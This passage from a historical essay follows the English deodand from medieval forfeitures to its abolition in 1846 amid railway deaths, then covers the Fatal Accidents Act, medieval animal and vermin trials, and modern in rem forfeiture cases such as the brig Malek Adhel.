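The law set the amount at the price of whatever the jurors named, which fits none of these purposes. Forfeiting his horse cost the earl of Lincoln 1,600 times the value of the rocks forfeited at Boston, though each forfeiture followed one death. Neither sum depended on what the dead person had earned or whether anyone had been careless. The Roman rule at least took the loss into account.

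Basing the forfeit on the thing's value could even discourage safety. Suppose a carter replaces a rotten cart worth 3 shillings with a sound one worth 9. If the new cart is half as likely to kill someone, he can still expect to forfeit one and a half times as much on average, because each death costs him three times as much. The Commons made the same point when it complained about new ships. Jurors could correct for this by adjusting the price or picking a cheaper part, but an owner could not know in advance whether they would.

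Deodands may also have made the inquest's account of a death more detailed. Coroners would have held inquests anyway, since they also had to investigate killings, but a jury that had to name and value a deodand had to say what had struck the victim and which parts had been moving. Because the same finding decided what the owner would lose, jurors who blamed rocks or manure may have been describing the accident or protecting a boat from forfeiture, and it is unclear from the record which.

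The threat of forfeiture also gave families a reason to hide a death. Butler retells a miracle story about Robert and Leticia Russell, whose oxcart crushed their son Geoffrey. Afraid of losing the cart and oxen, they told no one, put the body in bed and prayed to Saint Thomas de Cantilupe, who brought the boy back to life. The people who told the story must have found the parents' fear believable, though it isn't evidence of how often parents hid deaths.

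A forfeited cart usually stayed on the road, but when William Swan fell into a well at Wigston in 1397 and drowned, the coroner ordered the well destroyed. The economists Buiter and Sibert (2020), in *Why Punish Corporations for Employees' Crimes*, present this as the ritual sacrifice of an object, but destroying the well also prevented anyone else from falling in.

Historians used to think that deodands faded away between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries. Sutton has since found "extensive and valuable deodands" in eighteenth-century Holderness, in Yorkshire, and others in Marlborough and Westminster. Pervukhin suggests that juries may have kept declaring them without attracting much official attention. By then the Crown had sold most of its rights to lords and towns, so it had little reason to keep track of them.

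## Railway deaths and the abolition of the deodand in 1846

In October 1841 an accident on the London and Brighton Railway injured a Dr Carpue and killed his servants. Carpue sued the company and won, according to a December 1842 newspaper report in Cuckfield Connections' *1842* (2020), a local history page. The servants' families could claim nothing.

Two rules prevented bereaved relatives from recovering damages. An injured person's right to sue ended at death, and in *Baker v Bolton* (1808), a case about a woman who died after a stagecoach accident, Lord Ellenborough ruled that relatives had no claim of their own for the loss. John Campbell, who had reported the case as a barrister, was a peer by 1845 and wanted to change the law. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he told the House of Lords that a man whose wife fell from a coach and died on the spot could not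 recover even the cost of her funeral. If a victim started a lawsuit and then died, the suit ended and the family had to pay its costs as well as the doctor's bill.

The usual justification was that a life was too valuable to price. According to Hansard, Lord Brougham complained in April 1846 that judges who could not give an infinite value for a life had refused to give any value at all. As a result, a careless railway company could owe more for breaking a passenger's leg than for killing him. In Scotland and France, relatives could claim compensation for a death. Hansard records that in February 1842 an MP asked whether the government meant to end the anomaly in England, and the Attorney General replied that he knew of no such intention.

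### Fines under an old name

Inquest juries could not award damages, but in the railway age they began to use the deodand as a fine. In April 1833 a train of three sand wagons killed a girl called Jane Hazell, and the jury declared a deodand of £2 on one wagon and its load, the first recorded on a railway. Kirton-Darling quotes a law magazine that reported deodands rising during 1840 to £500, £800 and finally £2,000.

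Jurors sometimes gave their reasons for imposing a deodand. In 1840 Thomas Wadeson was steering a steam carriage through London for its owner, the engineer Sir George Cayley. The carriage struck a bank while avoiding a boy, became unmanageable and ran into a silversmith's shop, where broken plate glass injured Wadeson's leg. He died after the leg became inflamed. The Spectator reported a verdict of accidental death and a deodand of £10, which the jurors imposed because they thought steam carriages too dangerous for ordinary roads.

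Late in 1840 a train with two engines ran into another engine near Harrow station, on the London and Birmingham Railway. Joseph Simpson, who was driving the front engine, died along with William Dawson. Simpson's stoker testified that there had been plenty of time to stop when the red light came into view, but Simpson had left some of the steam on. On an earlier day he had driven straight over a red signal board between the rails. The jury found that Simpson had murdered Dawson, and imposed a deodand of £2,000 on the two engines and their tenders. The Spectator reported that the jury also blamed the directors for keeping such a reckless driver and for giving printed instructions to men who could not read.

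Early on 24 December 1841, a Great Western goods train hit earth that had slipped onto the line at Sonning, near Reading. The Spectator reported that the 37 passengers, mostly stonemasons and their wives, were riding between the engine and a long line of heavily laden wagons. The wagons crushed the passenger carriages. The company's engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, told the inquest that passengers were safest in front of the wagons, because another train might run into the back. The jury called the deaths accidental but imposed a deodand of £1,000, blaming the company for putting the carriages so near the engine and for not watching the cutting properly.

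Some accounts put the Sonning deodand at £1,000 and others at £1,100, because there were two inquests. The first jury set £1,000 for the eight people who died at the scene. A second jury added £100 for a ninth person, who died in hospital six days later.

| Year | The death | Deodand | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | A coach runs over a hairdresser in London | £50 | His widow received it |
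| 1825 | A labourer carrying a cask of ginger falls down a hole | £10 | His widow received it |
| 1840 | Wadeson, on Cayley's steam carriage | £10 | Unclear |
| 1840 | Simpson and Dawson, at Harrow | £2,000 | Quashed and never paid |
| 1841 | Nine passengers, at Sonning | £1,100 in all | Quashed and never paid |

The Times reported that friends of the Sonning dead would get £100 each. Some of them wrote to Robert Palmer, the lord of the manor, who had to explain that the money might never be his. Sutton later found no payment to Palmer in the company's accounts, though the company did pay hospital bills for the injured.

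An owner had far more reason to hire barristers over a deodand of £2,000 than over one of £10. After a fatal accident on the Eastern Counties line in 1840, The Spectator printed a juror's remark that the company did not intend to pay a shilling, although the lord of the manor reportedly meant to divide the money between three widows. A jury could sometimes do better by bargaining. In 1833 one apparently got a shipowner to support John Skinner's widow by threatening a deodand.

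The sums suggest that jurors were setting penalties, although in law the deodand was the thing or its price. Smith, a legal historian, argued that juries had little choice about the large railway deodands, because the old rule on motion took in the whole train and nobody could pretend that a train was cheap. Kirton-Darling replies that they could still have chosen a low figure or a single wagon, as Jane Hazell's jury did. The £1,000 deodand at Sonning supports Kirton-Darling. In 1851 The Spectator put the price of a locomotive at £1,200 or more and a carriage at about £300, so if prices were similar ten years earlier, £1,000 would not have covered even the engine.

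### A finding that defeated itself

The deodand was a poor tool for punishing negligence. As Campbell explained the law in 1845, it did not punish the owner. If someone's carelessness amounted to manslaughter, the jury was supposed to return a verdict against that person, and there could be no deodand.

Juries let blameless owners off and imposed heavy deodands where they saw gross neglect. But if the *inquisition* (the formal record of the inquest) described gross neglect, the owner's lawyers could argue that the jury had described manslaughter and returned the wrong verdict. Campbell said the Court of Queen's Bench had quashed such findings almost without exception for ten years.

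The verdict the judges wanted would often have achieved nothing. At Harrow the guilty man, Simpson, was dead, and the directors who had kept him in his job had not been driving the train.

Campbell's account of the rule was also simpler than the old law. In the same speech he said that if someone took his sword without permission and killed a man with it, the sword was forfeit. His bill ended a requirement to state the weapon's value in a murder indictment. That requirement makes little sense unless the Crown had once claimed murder weapons.

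Thomas Wakley, the coroner at Harrow, had expected a challenge. He was a surgeon, a radical MP and the founder of the medical journal The Lancet, and he suspected that the judges would dismiss anything drafted by a medical coroner. According to the account he gave the Commons in July 1846, reported in Hansard, his solicitors drew up the inquisition, and the Attorney General revised and approved it. Wakley then took it to Serjeant Stephen, a leading barrister, who kept it for 48 hours, changed nothing and said that "it would hold water". The Queen's Bench declared it worthless. Wakley did not tell the Commons why, but a verdict of murder was the kind of finding that, on Campbell's account, ruled out a deodand.

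Other inquisitions failed on different technical points. Kirton-Darling notes that owners did not win every challenge and cites one that a railway company lost in 1839.

### Campbell, Wakley and Wortley

Campbell introduced his bill to abolish deodands in February 1845 and argued for it partly by ridiculing the existing law. If a man fell from his horse into a mill-race and the mill-wheel killed him, the Crown could take both the horse and the wheel. If a drunk passenger fell off a stagecoach and under its wheels, the other passengers could lose their luggage.

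His more serious complaint was that jurors sitting over the body of someone who had just died were too angry to punish anyone fairly, and that the owner, who was not on trial, had no proper chance to answer. Owners had more chance to answer at railway inquests than at others, since companies almost always sent a lawyer and at least one director. At the Sonning inquest, Brunel questioned a witness through the coroner.

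Wakley objected to the deodand because it did not help him prevent deaths. He thought it missed people who deserved blame, such as a stable keeper who lent an unmanageable horse to a drunken apprentice. Yet a jury could impose a deodand on a railway company that had examined its wheels before the train left.

Campbell conceded that fear of a deodand might make coach and railway companies more careful, so he would not abolish deodands unless families gained a right to sue. Lord Denman, the Lord Chief Justice, called the law barbarous. But according to Hansard, he told the Lords in May 1846 that deodands were "the only security now against death being caused by reckless conduct". They offered little security, since Denman himself had struck down an £800 deodand in 1842.

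Lord Lyttelton had introduced a separate bill in 1845 to let families sue. Neither bill became law that year, and Campbell brought both back in 1846. Hansard's *House Of Commons* reports the main objection, made on 11 August in the last Commons debate on deodands. J. S. Wortley, a lawyer and MP, agreed that the law was absurd, but argued that it gave the poor "a cheap and ready compensation". He feared that families would have to sue the careless employee, who was usually "a man of straw" with no money to pay them. He asked for a committee to reconsider the whole subject.

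The Attorney General, Sir John Jervis, replied that a deodand depended on the value of the object, not on the family's loss. Parliament also could not redirect the money to families without the lords of manors who owned the right to deodands demanding compensation. The Commons rejected Wortley's proposal by 51 votes to 6. The Deodands Act received royal assent on 18 August, and the Fatal Accidents Act followed on 26 August.

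By then Wortley was defending the deodand when it hardly existed for railway deaths. A minister told the House that the Queen's Bench had quashed almost every deodand juries had lately imposed. Owners must still have been paying some smaller ones, because another speaker believed deodands brought the Crown £700 or £800 a year. Hansard records that the borough of Liverpool, which also received deodands, petitioned against abolition. But the poor did not necessarily receive any of that money.

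### Why Parliament abolished it

The law's absurdity alone does not explain why Parliament abolished deodands in 1846, since it had been absurd for centuries. Campbell's example of the horse and the mill-wheel would have worked just as well a century earlier.

Railways explain the timing better. One MP calculated that in two sessions Parliament had approved railway schemes needing £210 million. Kirton-Darling reports that the historian Elisabeth Cawthon thinks employers, lawyers and judges outraged by the inquests privately put pressure on Parliament. Railway companies had a motive, because a contested inquest brought them legal fees and bad publicity even if they never paid the deodand.

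Campbell expected railway companies to resist his two bills, one to abolish deodands and the other to let bereaved families sue for damages. He had heard that one company alone could muster eighty votes in the Commons. Together the bills were a bad bargain for the companies, which would exchange fines they rarely paid for damages they would have to pay. Perhaps they wanted the abolition bill and disliked the damages bill, and abolition made the damages bill easier to accept. In that case lobbying helps to explain why deodands were abolished, but not why families gained a right to sue.

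Kirton-Darling argues that Parliament's real objection was to the freedom of inquest juries. In this account, abolition took decisions about a death away from neighbours, who often met in a public house, and replaced them with a claim by the family in a formal court. The deodand could have survived in another form. In 1841 a writer in a law magazine proposed letting juries give part of it to the victim's family. Smith thought it was already developing into compensation, though slowly and haphazardly. As late as July 1846 the Attorney General told the Commons that using the deodand to help families was desirable, and that the difficulty was whether to abolish it or how to apply it.

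This distrust best explains why Parliament abolished the deodand instead of reforming it, though the lords' likely demand for compensation also mattered. The distrust did not extend to all juries. Jervis said he had great reliance on the judgment of an English jury. After the vote, according to Hansard, Campbell looked forward to juries awarding enough to teach careless railway companies "a proper lesson". He was happy for a jury to punish a company, provided it did so in a trial.

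### What families gained

Under the Fatal Accidents Act, a family could claim only if the dead person could have sued had he survived. In 1861 Charles Dickens's magazine All the Year Round (available at Dickens Journals Online) explained the Act clause by clause. The dead person's executor or administrator had to bring the case within twelve months, on behalf of a husband, wife, parent or child, including grandparents, grandchildren and step-relations. The jury decided the total damages and how to divide them.

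The change could bring a passenger's family a large sum. In an 1853 case reported in Dickens Journals Online, witnesses said that a train had been travelling at 40 miles an hour over decayed sleepers and loose bolts when it left the line. The company stopped the trial by offering £3,000 to the widow and children of a passenger named Carati, three times what the first Sonning jury had set for eight deaths. Settling five other claims from the same accident brought the company's total payout to £7,300.

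Damages depended on the money relatives had lost, so they varied with the victim's income. A defender of the railways complained in 1852, in a report in Dickens Journals Online, that a company might have to pay £20,000 for a Lord Chancellor who had paid the same fare as everyone else. Companies also paid little for the death of a badly paid man. Relatives got nothing for grief, and a niece who had depended entirely on her uncle had no claim.

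Other families had a claim but could not use it. A deodand had required nothing of the family, but now someone had to prove negligence and financial loss in court, which was expensive. Some people were too poor even to go through probate, which gave an executor or administrator authority to sue. The Act also excluded people whose relationship to the dead person the law did not recognise.

The Fatal Accidents Act of 1846 did least for workers' families. Judges held that employees had accepted the risks of the job, including the carelessness of their fellow workers. An injured miner or engine driver therefore often had no claim against his employer, and if he died, his widow had none either. During the debates, Sir James Graham had worried that one pit explosion might bring ninety lawsuits against a colliery's owners. In 1853 a mines inspector wrote that, however gross the neglect had been,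 "all interests are arrayed against the survivors".

Raw (2013), in *Compassion without Compensation*, puts much of the blame on Baron Bramwell, an influential judge who used the common law to stop injured employees from recovering damages. In 1862 an MP tried to change employers' liability with a bill recorded in Hansard (*Accidents Compensation Bill*), but Parliament did not pass an Employers' Liability Act until 1880.

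Kirton-Darling calls Wortley's fears prescient, and Wortley was right about the cost of going to court. He was wrong that passengers' families would be left to sue a man of straw, someone too poor to pay damages, because they could sue the company. A railwayman's widow, however, often did face that problem, because she could sue only the workmate who had made the mistake.

### Accidents that companies could afford

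On 30 April 1851, the day of the Chester races, a fatal accident occurred in Sutton Tunnel. The inquest jury found that the railway had not posted anyone at the entrances to stop two trains from being inside at once. The jury could no longer declare a deodand, so it censured the company and recommended guards at the tunnel, lights in the carriages and longer gaps between trains.

The Spectator doubted that any penalty a jury was likely to set would make companies follow such advice. Each crash already cost them hundreds or thousands of pounds in wrecked engines and carriages, but they still let crashes happen because they focused more on what they saved on wages. Passengers could not punish them either, since often only one line went where they wanted to go.

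Suppose a company could prevent one crash a year by spending £5,000 on extra signalmen, and a crash destroys £3,000 worth of rolling stock. The company saves money by letting the crash happen. A deodand of £1,000 raises the cost of the crash to £4,000, which is still less than the cost of the signalmen. Damages of £7,300, as in the 1853 case, would instead raise it to £10,300, making the signalmen cheaper. The magazine's argument therefore works well against the deodand but less well against the new Act, at least when the victims were passengers with good incomes.

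The Spectator also pointed out that any penalty fell on the shareholders, each of whom lost only a fraction of it. It wanted Parliament to create a special court, like a court-martial, that could punish the managers, if necessary by transporting them to a penal colony. It predicted that transporting "a director or two" would soon make the railways safe.

Ten years later All the Year Round said that railway boards had learned some sharp lessons from the Fatal Accidents Act but were still tempted to save money by running risks. A recent disaster at Kentish Town had followed a mistake by a 19-year-old in charge of the signals. He earned 14 shillings a week, and every other day he worked fifteen and a half hours.

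## Trials of animals and objects

Exodus 21 required people to stone an ox that gored someone to death and forbade eating its meat. The owner normally lost only the animal. But if the ox had gored before and he had ignored a warning to keep it in, he faced death too, though he might be able to ransom his life. The owner's punishment depended on the warning, much as a master's liability in Rome depended on what he knew, but the ox was stoned either way. Unlike noxal surrender or the deodand, the stoning gave nobody anything of value.

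*The Historical and Contemporary Prosecution and Punishment of Animals* (Girgen, 2003) describes a court in ancient Athens that heard cases in which the killer was unknown or missing, an animal, or an object such as a falling stone. The court sat at the Prytaneion, a public hall. Plato set out a similar procedure in the *Laws*, his plan for an imaginary city. The dead person's relatives would prosecute the animal, and after a conviction people would kill it and throw the body across the frontier. Plato made an exception for animals that killed someone while competing in public games.

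Most scholars think the purpose of the Athenian proceedings was to remove pollution. On this view, a killing stained the whole city, and the dead person's avenging spirit might send plague or drought until someone dealt with the killer. Geoffrey MacCormack preferred the practical explanation that an animal that has killed may kill again. That would justify killing an ox, but not putting a stone on trial. The evidence is thin, since Aristotle is the only classical writer who refers explicitly to the proceedings, and nothing directly shows that the court ever tried an animal.

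### Pigs before judges, weevils before bishops

The medieval evidence is better, but it covers two different practices.

| | Secular trials | Church proceedings |
|---|---|---|
| The accused | One or a few domestic animals, most often pigs | A whole swarm or species, such as weevils, mice or snails |
| The harm | Killing or injuring a person | Eating crops |
| Custody | The authorities held the animal, sometimes in the town prison | None, since nobody could round up a swarm |
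| Usual result | An executioner hanged the animal | The judge ordered the pests to leave, then cursed them |

Qualified magistrates passed the sentences in properly constituted courts, as the historian Esther Cohen stressed in *Law, Folklore and Animal Lore* (1986), so neither kind of trial was a folk custom. Cohen also identified a later, mixed kind of trial, influenced by the persecution of witches. In 1474, for example, the authorities in Basel burned a cock at the stake for laying an egg, because people believed such an egg could hatch a basilisk, a monster that killed with its gaze or smell.

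### Savigny, 1457

Shortly before Christmas 1456, a sow and her six piglets killed a five-year-old boy, Jehan Martin, at Savigny-sur-Étang in Burgundy. Officers of the local lady, Katherine de Barnault, imprisoned all seven animals, and her judge heard the case on 10 January 1457. The trial record, which Gins (2023) uses in *Casting Justice Before Swine*, lists the judge, the prosecutor, nine named witnesses, the executioner, and a lawyer and a notary who both served the duke of Burgundy. Gins suspects that the duke's men were there because the lady had no right to impose the most severe punishments on her own authority.

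The judge convicted the sow and sentenced her to hang upside down. The court then met again to decide about the piglets. Since nobody could prove that they had eaten any of the boy, it offered them back to their owner, Jehan Bailly, if he would vouch for their future conduct. When he refused, the court gave them to the lady of Savigny, so the case produced something close to a deodand as well as a punishment.

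Evans wrote that the court spared the piglets partly because of their youth and their mother's bad example, and many others, including Humphrey, repeat the point about youth. In Gins's account of the record, the court's only reason was lack of proof. According to the same record, the killing happened through the "fault and blame" of Bailly, but the sow was hanged rather than him.

### The weevils of Saint-Julien

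In 1545 weevils attacked the vineyards of Saint-Julien, a village in the Alps, and a lawsuit followed. According to Girgen, the church court appointed lawyers for the weevils, heard both sides and recommended public prayers instead of passing sentence. The villagers prayed in May 1546, and the weevils reportedly disappeared.

The weevils came back decades later, and the case went to trial in 1587. The original lawyers had died, so the court appointed new ones. Pierre Rembaud, who represented the weevils, asked the judge to dismiss the case. He argued from Genesis that God had made the animals before human beings and had given them every green plant for food, so the weevils had the older right to the vines.

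While the lawyers argued, the villagers met in the square and offered the weevils a piece of land called La Grand Feisse. They drew up an elaborate contract that described its boundaries precisely. Rembaud rejected the offer, arguing that the land was too barren to feed his clients. The villagers' lawyer disagreed, and the judge sent experts to inspect the land. The decision is lost because rodents or insects destroyed the last page of the record.

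The bishop's court at Lausanne used a quicker procedure, which Dinzelbacher (2002) reconstructs from the court's papers in *Animal Trials*. A messenger summoned the pests to appear on a certain day. At the hearing, the judge took one of them in his hand and ordered it to leave the area by a deadline. If the damage continued, he cursed the whole species and, although insects were not members of the Church, excommunicated it.

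### How much of this happened

Evans took many of his cases from nineteenth-century collectors, who were often vague about their sources. The historian Sara McDougall, interviewed in Atlas Obscura's *The Truth and Myth Behind Animal Trials in the Middle Ages*, says some of the medieval cases were inventions or exercises to keep law students awake, but she is confident that others took place.

One of the most famous cases is doubtful. In the 1520s the French lawyer Bartholomew Chassenée supposedly defended the rats of Autun, which had eaten the barley crop. He is said to have argued that one summons could not reach rats in so many villages, and later that the rats could not travel safely because of the cats. According to McDougall, someone made up the whole story to defame him. Dinzelbacher thinks it may have arisen from confusion between Chassenée's own cases and others he discussed in his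 book on the subject, while Girgen tells it as fact.

Even good cases can rest on thin evidence. The original record from Savigny is missing, and Gins had to use a transcript that a legal scholar published in 1829. The trial of the mice of Glurns, in southern Tyrol, seems better documented than that of the rats of Autun. Dinzelbacher reports that the documents are still in local archives. In 1520 a judge banished the mice from the fields and gave the pregnant and the very young extra time to leave. Girgen, following Evans, describes what is clearly the same case, but identifies the animals as moles and dates it to 1519.

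The strongest evidence comes from accountants. MacGregor (2019), in *Criminalising Animals in Medieval France*, went back to the financial records of Burgundy and compared them with receipts from Normandy and the area around Paris. Clerks entered the costs of executing animals among their other expenses, with no sign of surprise:

| Place and year | What the authorities paid for |
|---|---|
| Pont-de-l'Arche, 1349 | 146 days in prison for a pig, at 2 deniers a day |
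| Pontailler, 1350 | Five carpenters for two days, to repair the gallows before an execution |
| Duesme, 1386 | An executioner who travelled nearly 80 km, and about 22 metres of rope |
| Mantes, 1403 | An executioner from Paris, a cart, ropes and new gloves |
| Rouvre, 1404 | A gallows for three pigs |

The prison at Pont-de-l'Arche charged the same daily rate for a man suspected of stealing cloth as for an animal. These receipts show that officials formally executed animals, but they do not prove that a judge heard evidence first. Gins therefore uses "trial" as shorthand for any legal action against an animal.

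Gins counts at least 52 legal actions against pigs from the thirteenth to the nineteenth century, and pigs account for more than half of the cases in premodern France. The 200 or so known animal trials, spread over a thousand years, are too few to establish that such trials were common, as Girgen says, but so many court records have perished that the trials can't be assumed to have been rare either. It is safe to say that authorities in France executed pigs dozens of times. England, which had the deodand, seems to have had no such trials in the Middle Ages.

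### Did the courts believe that animals were guilty?

The language of the records suggests that courts attributed intent and guilt to animals. MacGregor finds that French clerks accused animals more often of murder, which meant a planned or secret killing, than of homicide, which could be committed in sudden anger. In 1379, after three sows killed a swineherd's son, the authorities arrested the rest of the two herds as accomplices because those pigs had rushed up squealing, as if they approved. In 1595 the magistrates of Leiden recorded that a dog had confessed, without torture, to biting a child.

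In 1283 the jurist Philippe de Beaumanoir was already objecting that animals could not commit crimes because they did not understand good and evil, and that only the greed of lords kept the custom going. The sixteenth-century writer Jean Duret said that people hanged animals "as if they had reason", which suggests that he thought they had none. Dinzelbacher takes the language of the trials more literally, at least in the church cases, because courts summoned grubs to give their side of the story. But a clerk with only one form for a summons would have written the same words whatever he believed about grubs. In MacGregor's explanation, following the procedure turned the animal into a criminal, so the court needed no prior belief about its mind.

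J. J. Finkelstein, a scholar of ancient law, argued that an ox that killed a person had rebelled against the order of creation, whatever it intended, because God had given human beings dominion over animals. He thought that European courts were carrying out this biblical idea. Cohen similarly saw the executions as a gesture that restored a disturbed balance in the universe.

The theory that animals were executed for disturbing the order of creation explains Exodus better than it explains the French trials. Some of the European evidence fits the theory. In 1553 the authorities in Frankfurt threw the bodies of several executed pigs into the river, though the meat was good. In 1621 the law faculty at Leipzig advised burying a cow that had killed a woman and said nobody should eat its flesh or tan its hide. But in 1578 the city of Ghent sold an executed cow as butcher's meat and divided the money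 between the injured party and the poor. French executioners also hanged pigs instead of stoning them. Girgen reports that judges sometimes spared an ox or a horse because it was valuable, although under the theory a valuable animal disturbs the order of creation as much as a cheap one.

The law professor Paul Schiff Berman thought that a trial helped a community recover from a frightening event by giving it an agreed story about what had happened. Humphrey similarly thought that trials made the world seem lawful. Gins objects that both assume medieval people lived in constant anxiety, and that a courtroom would not have comforted an owner who feared punishment or parents who feared an acquittal. These claims are hard to test because receipts and court sentences do not record how anyone felt afterwards. Berman also warned against looking for one explanation of every trial.

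In *Crimes against Reproduction*, Arseneault and Collard (2023) connect the secular trials to states' growing control over sex, marriage and child-rearing. They point out that the most common charges were bestiality and killing infants, and that animal trials and witch trials peaked in the same centuries. Bestiality seems to fit this account, since courts usually killed the animal along with the person, although in 1750 a French court acquitted a donkey after a prior and other local people signed a certificate of her good character. The infant deaths fit less well. Courts also hanged animals that killed grown men, and pigs killed small children because they wandered freely where the children lay. The laws Arseneault and Collard cite date from 1556 and 1623, long after most of MacGregor's receipts.

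### Warning the owners

Some people at the time gave a simpler reason. The French lawyer Laurent Bouchel wrote in 1615 that the sight of a pig on the gallows warned parents, nurses and servants not to leave infants alone, and owners to shut their pigs in. In 1567 a court at Senlis condemned a sow for killing a baby girl and told local people to watch their animals or face a fine and perhaps physical punishment.

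If the aim was to teach owners a lesson, hanging the pig was a roundabout way to do it. A fine would have hurt the owner more, and it would have earned the court money instead of costing it money. In a case from 1317, a horse killed a man at Bondy, near Paris, and its owner hid it before the judges could seize it. The judges made him pay a fine and the value of the horse, and they also had a figure of the horse dragged to the gallows and hanged. The payment alone should have been enough to teach owners a lesson, and it was all that an English sheriff would have wanted.

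Hanging a model horse protected nobody from the real one and added little to the owner's loss, but it showed everyone who passed the gallows that the court's power reached even a horse it could not catch. This fits the other expenses too, since a lord who rebuilt a gallows for three pigs could display a working gallows afterwards. Gins cites MacGregor's later work on how the dukes of Burgundy used the right to impose the gravest punishments to mark out their territory. The lord was spending money to show his authority, so this was not the greed that Beaumanoir complained of. Showing authority probably explains the form of the secular trials better than any belief about pigs, though it does not explain why ordinary villagers accepted them.

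### Did the vermin trials sell tithes?

None of this explains the trials of weevils, which courts could not hang. The legal scholar William Ewald concluded that nobody knows, or has ever known, what such trials were for. The economist Peter Leeson argues in *Vermin Trials* (2013) that the Church used them to make farmers pay their tithes.

The tithe was a tax of about 10 per cent on farm produce, and farmers could easily cheat by hiding part of the harvest. The Church could not watch every field, so it threatened cheats with sin, excommunication and damnation. The threat worked only on people who believed it. Suppose that *t* is the tithe rate and *f* is the harm a cheat would suffer, per unit of hidden grain, if the Church's curses were real. A farmer who thinks that they are real with probability *p* saves *t* on each unit he hides and expects to suffer *p* × *f*. He therefore pays in full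 only if

*p* is at least *t* / *f*

A vermin trial gave him evidence about *p*, because the court threatened the insects with the same curse. In Leeson's model, the insects always leave if the curse is real. If it is not, they may still leave for natural reasons, with a probability *j* that grows the longer the trial lasts. If they leave, the farmer's belief rises to

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *j*)

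Suppose *t* is 0.1 and *f* is 0.2, so the farmer pays in full only if he thinks the curse is at least 50 per cent likely to be real. He now thinks it 30 per cent likely. If the court draws out the trial until *j* is about 0.43, he expects the insects to leave with a probability of 60 per cent. If they leave, his belief rises to 50 per cent and he pays. If they stay, he stops believing in the curse and cheats, as he would have without a trial. The Church gains on average, even if the farmer knows exactly what the court is doing. With a shorter trial, the insects' departure would persuade him more, but they would be less likely to leave. With a longer one, they would usually leave, but he would attribute it to the weather.

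Leeson offers several kinds of evidence. Judges told farmers to pay their tithes, as at Troyes in 1516. The trials could be slow, and the one at Saint-Julien in 1587 took eight months. They clustered in eastern France, northern Italy and western Switzerland, where the Waldensians, a dissenting Christian movement, taught that the Church's curses were worthless. Leeson had no direct measure of heresy, so he used witch trials and the known Waldensian areas as rough substitutes. Comparing 572 witch trials with 62 vermin trials, he found that regions and centuries with more of one tended to have more of the other.

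The tithe orders are good evidence that clergy saw an opportunity, but the rest of the evidence is weaker. Leeson admits that his data are crude and that other things could explain the pattern. A region with busy courts and surviving archives would show more trials of both kinds, even if heresy had nothing to do with it. The prediction about length is also very easy to satisfy, since it requires only that courts did not convict at once, and some of Leeson's examples of delay come from the dubious story of the rats of Autun. There is no evidence for or against his more demanding prediction, that trials lasted longer where belief was stronger.

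Historians have other objections. Dinzelbacher points out that villagers asked for these proceedings, and Cohen found that theologians and jurists often opposed them. Gins complains that Leeson treats ordinary people as ignorant and easily led. That is a little unfair, because the farmer in Leeson's model reasons flawlessly, but this is also a problem for the model. When the pests stayed, the clergy said that God was punishing the people for their sins, and a farmer who had heard this excuse would know that a real curse might fail. So a failed trial should not have destroyed his belief, and a successful one should have strengthened it less than Leeson calculates.

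Villagers had reason to want these trials even without any plan by the Church. They had no effective pesticide, and farming manuals of the period recommended sprinkling fields with weasel ashes or with water used to wash a cat. A lawsuit against the pests was not obviously worse than these remedies. The trials may well have helped the Church collect more tithes, but that would explain why the clergy agreed to hold them more than why anyone thought of them.

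### Why the trials faded

Finkelstein credited learning and enlightenment with ending the trials. The criminologist Piers Beirne answered that the trials peaked when science was advancing fastest. The collected cases cluster between about 1450 and 1700, though better record-keeping may partly explain this. Other scholars point to growing sympathy for animals, or to the growth of towns, where people had less to do with livestock. Neither explanation fits the timing well, since many Europeans still lived beside pigs in 1800.

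Religion and law give a better clue to why the trials ended. Dinzelbacher finds that they tended not to survive in Reformed Protestant countries. In 1666 a church council in Bern reasoned that an ox had received no law, so it could not break one or be punished. Beaumanoir had made almost the same argument in 1283, so the argument itself cannot have ended the trials. The difference was that institutions now acted on it. Catholic France was slower, and its highest court upheld a sentence against an animal as late as 1726. The end of the Church proceedings also fits Leeson's account, because the duke of Savoy granted the Waldensians toleration in 1690, when vermin trials had almost stopped. But witch trials were dying out then too, so a general loss of faith in using courts against supernatural or inexplicable harm would fit equally well.

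Dinzelbacher knows of no medieval code that provided for animal trials. That may be why the practice needed no equivalent of the Deodands Act to end it. Courts held fewer of these trials during the eighteenth century, and these became less formal. Occasional cases continued, including a Swiss court's death sentence on a dog in 1906 for helping two men commit a robbery and murder. Modern proceedings against dangerous dogs look similar but usually depend on the risk that the dog will bite again.

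### What a hearing added

Villagers could not kill a plague of weevils on the spot, so a trial of vermin was not a substitute for doing so. The trial gave the village something to do until the weevils left, as they eventually would.

Killing the sow at Savigny that afternoon, without a hearing, would have made the village just as safe, and sooner. The hearing let the boy's family see the sow condemned in public, and it made someone check the facts. A dead child might be the victim of a parent or a neighbour, and some historians think courts wanted to rule this out before they blamed an animal. The need for proof also saved the piglets, which an angry crowd would probably have killed along with their mother. In the 1379 case, the duke of Burgundy pardoned nearly all of both herds and let only the three or four worst offenders die.

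The court at Savigny also had the means to deal with Bailly: witnesses, a prosecutor and a written statement that the death was his fault. The judge asked him to guarantee the good behaviour of six piglets, whereas the rule in Exodus would have required the court to ask whether anyone had warned him about the sow.

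## Forfeited property and dangerous dogs in present law

The judge at Savigny offered to return the piglets if their owner would answer for their conduct. English courts still make this kind of offer to dog owners, and the dog can be destroyed if its owner breaks the conditions. American courts still hear lawsuits in which the defendant is a ship, a car or a sum of cash. A government takes a car by forfeiture because of what someone has already done with it, whereas a court orders a dog destroyed to prevent what it might do next.

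### A brig as the defendant

On 30 June 1840 the brig *Malek Adhel* left New York on a trading voyage round Cape Horn, carrying a cannon, pistols and daggers. In testimony printed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844), the first mate said that the captain, Joseph Nunez, kept firing at passing ships. Nunez had forgotten to wind his chronometer, the clock sailors used to find their position, and he made some of the ships send theirs over. He told a Portuguese captain to pay $20 for the shot he had just fired at him, and the boat came back with the money, a jar of sweetmeats and a dog.

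When the brig reached Brazil, the crew went to the American consul, and a US warship seized the brig. The government sued the brig and its cargo under an 1819 law against piracy, but admitted that the owners had neither planned nor authorised anything Nunez did. The Supreme Court still upheld the forfeiture of the brig, but returned the cargo to the owners.

This was an action in rem, like the one against the 422 casks of wine. Officers seized the brig first, and its owners then had to contest the government's claim. Alexander and colleagues also mention a 1941 case against packages of "Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness". In the U.S. Supreme Court's *C. J. Hendry Co. v. Moore* (1943), the forfeited item was a fishing net.

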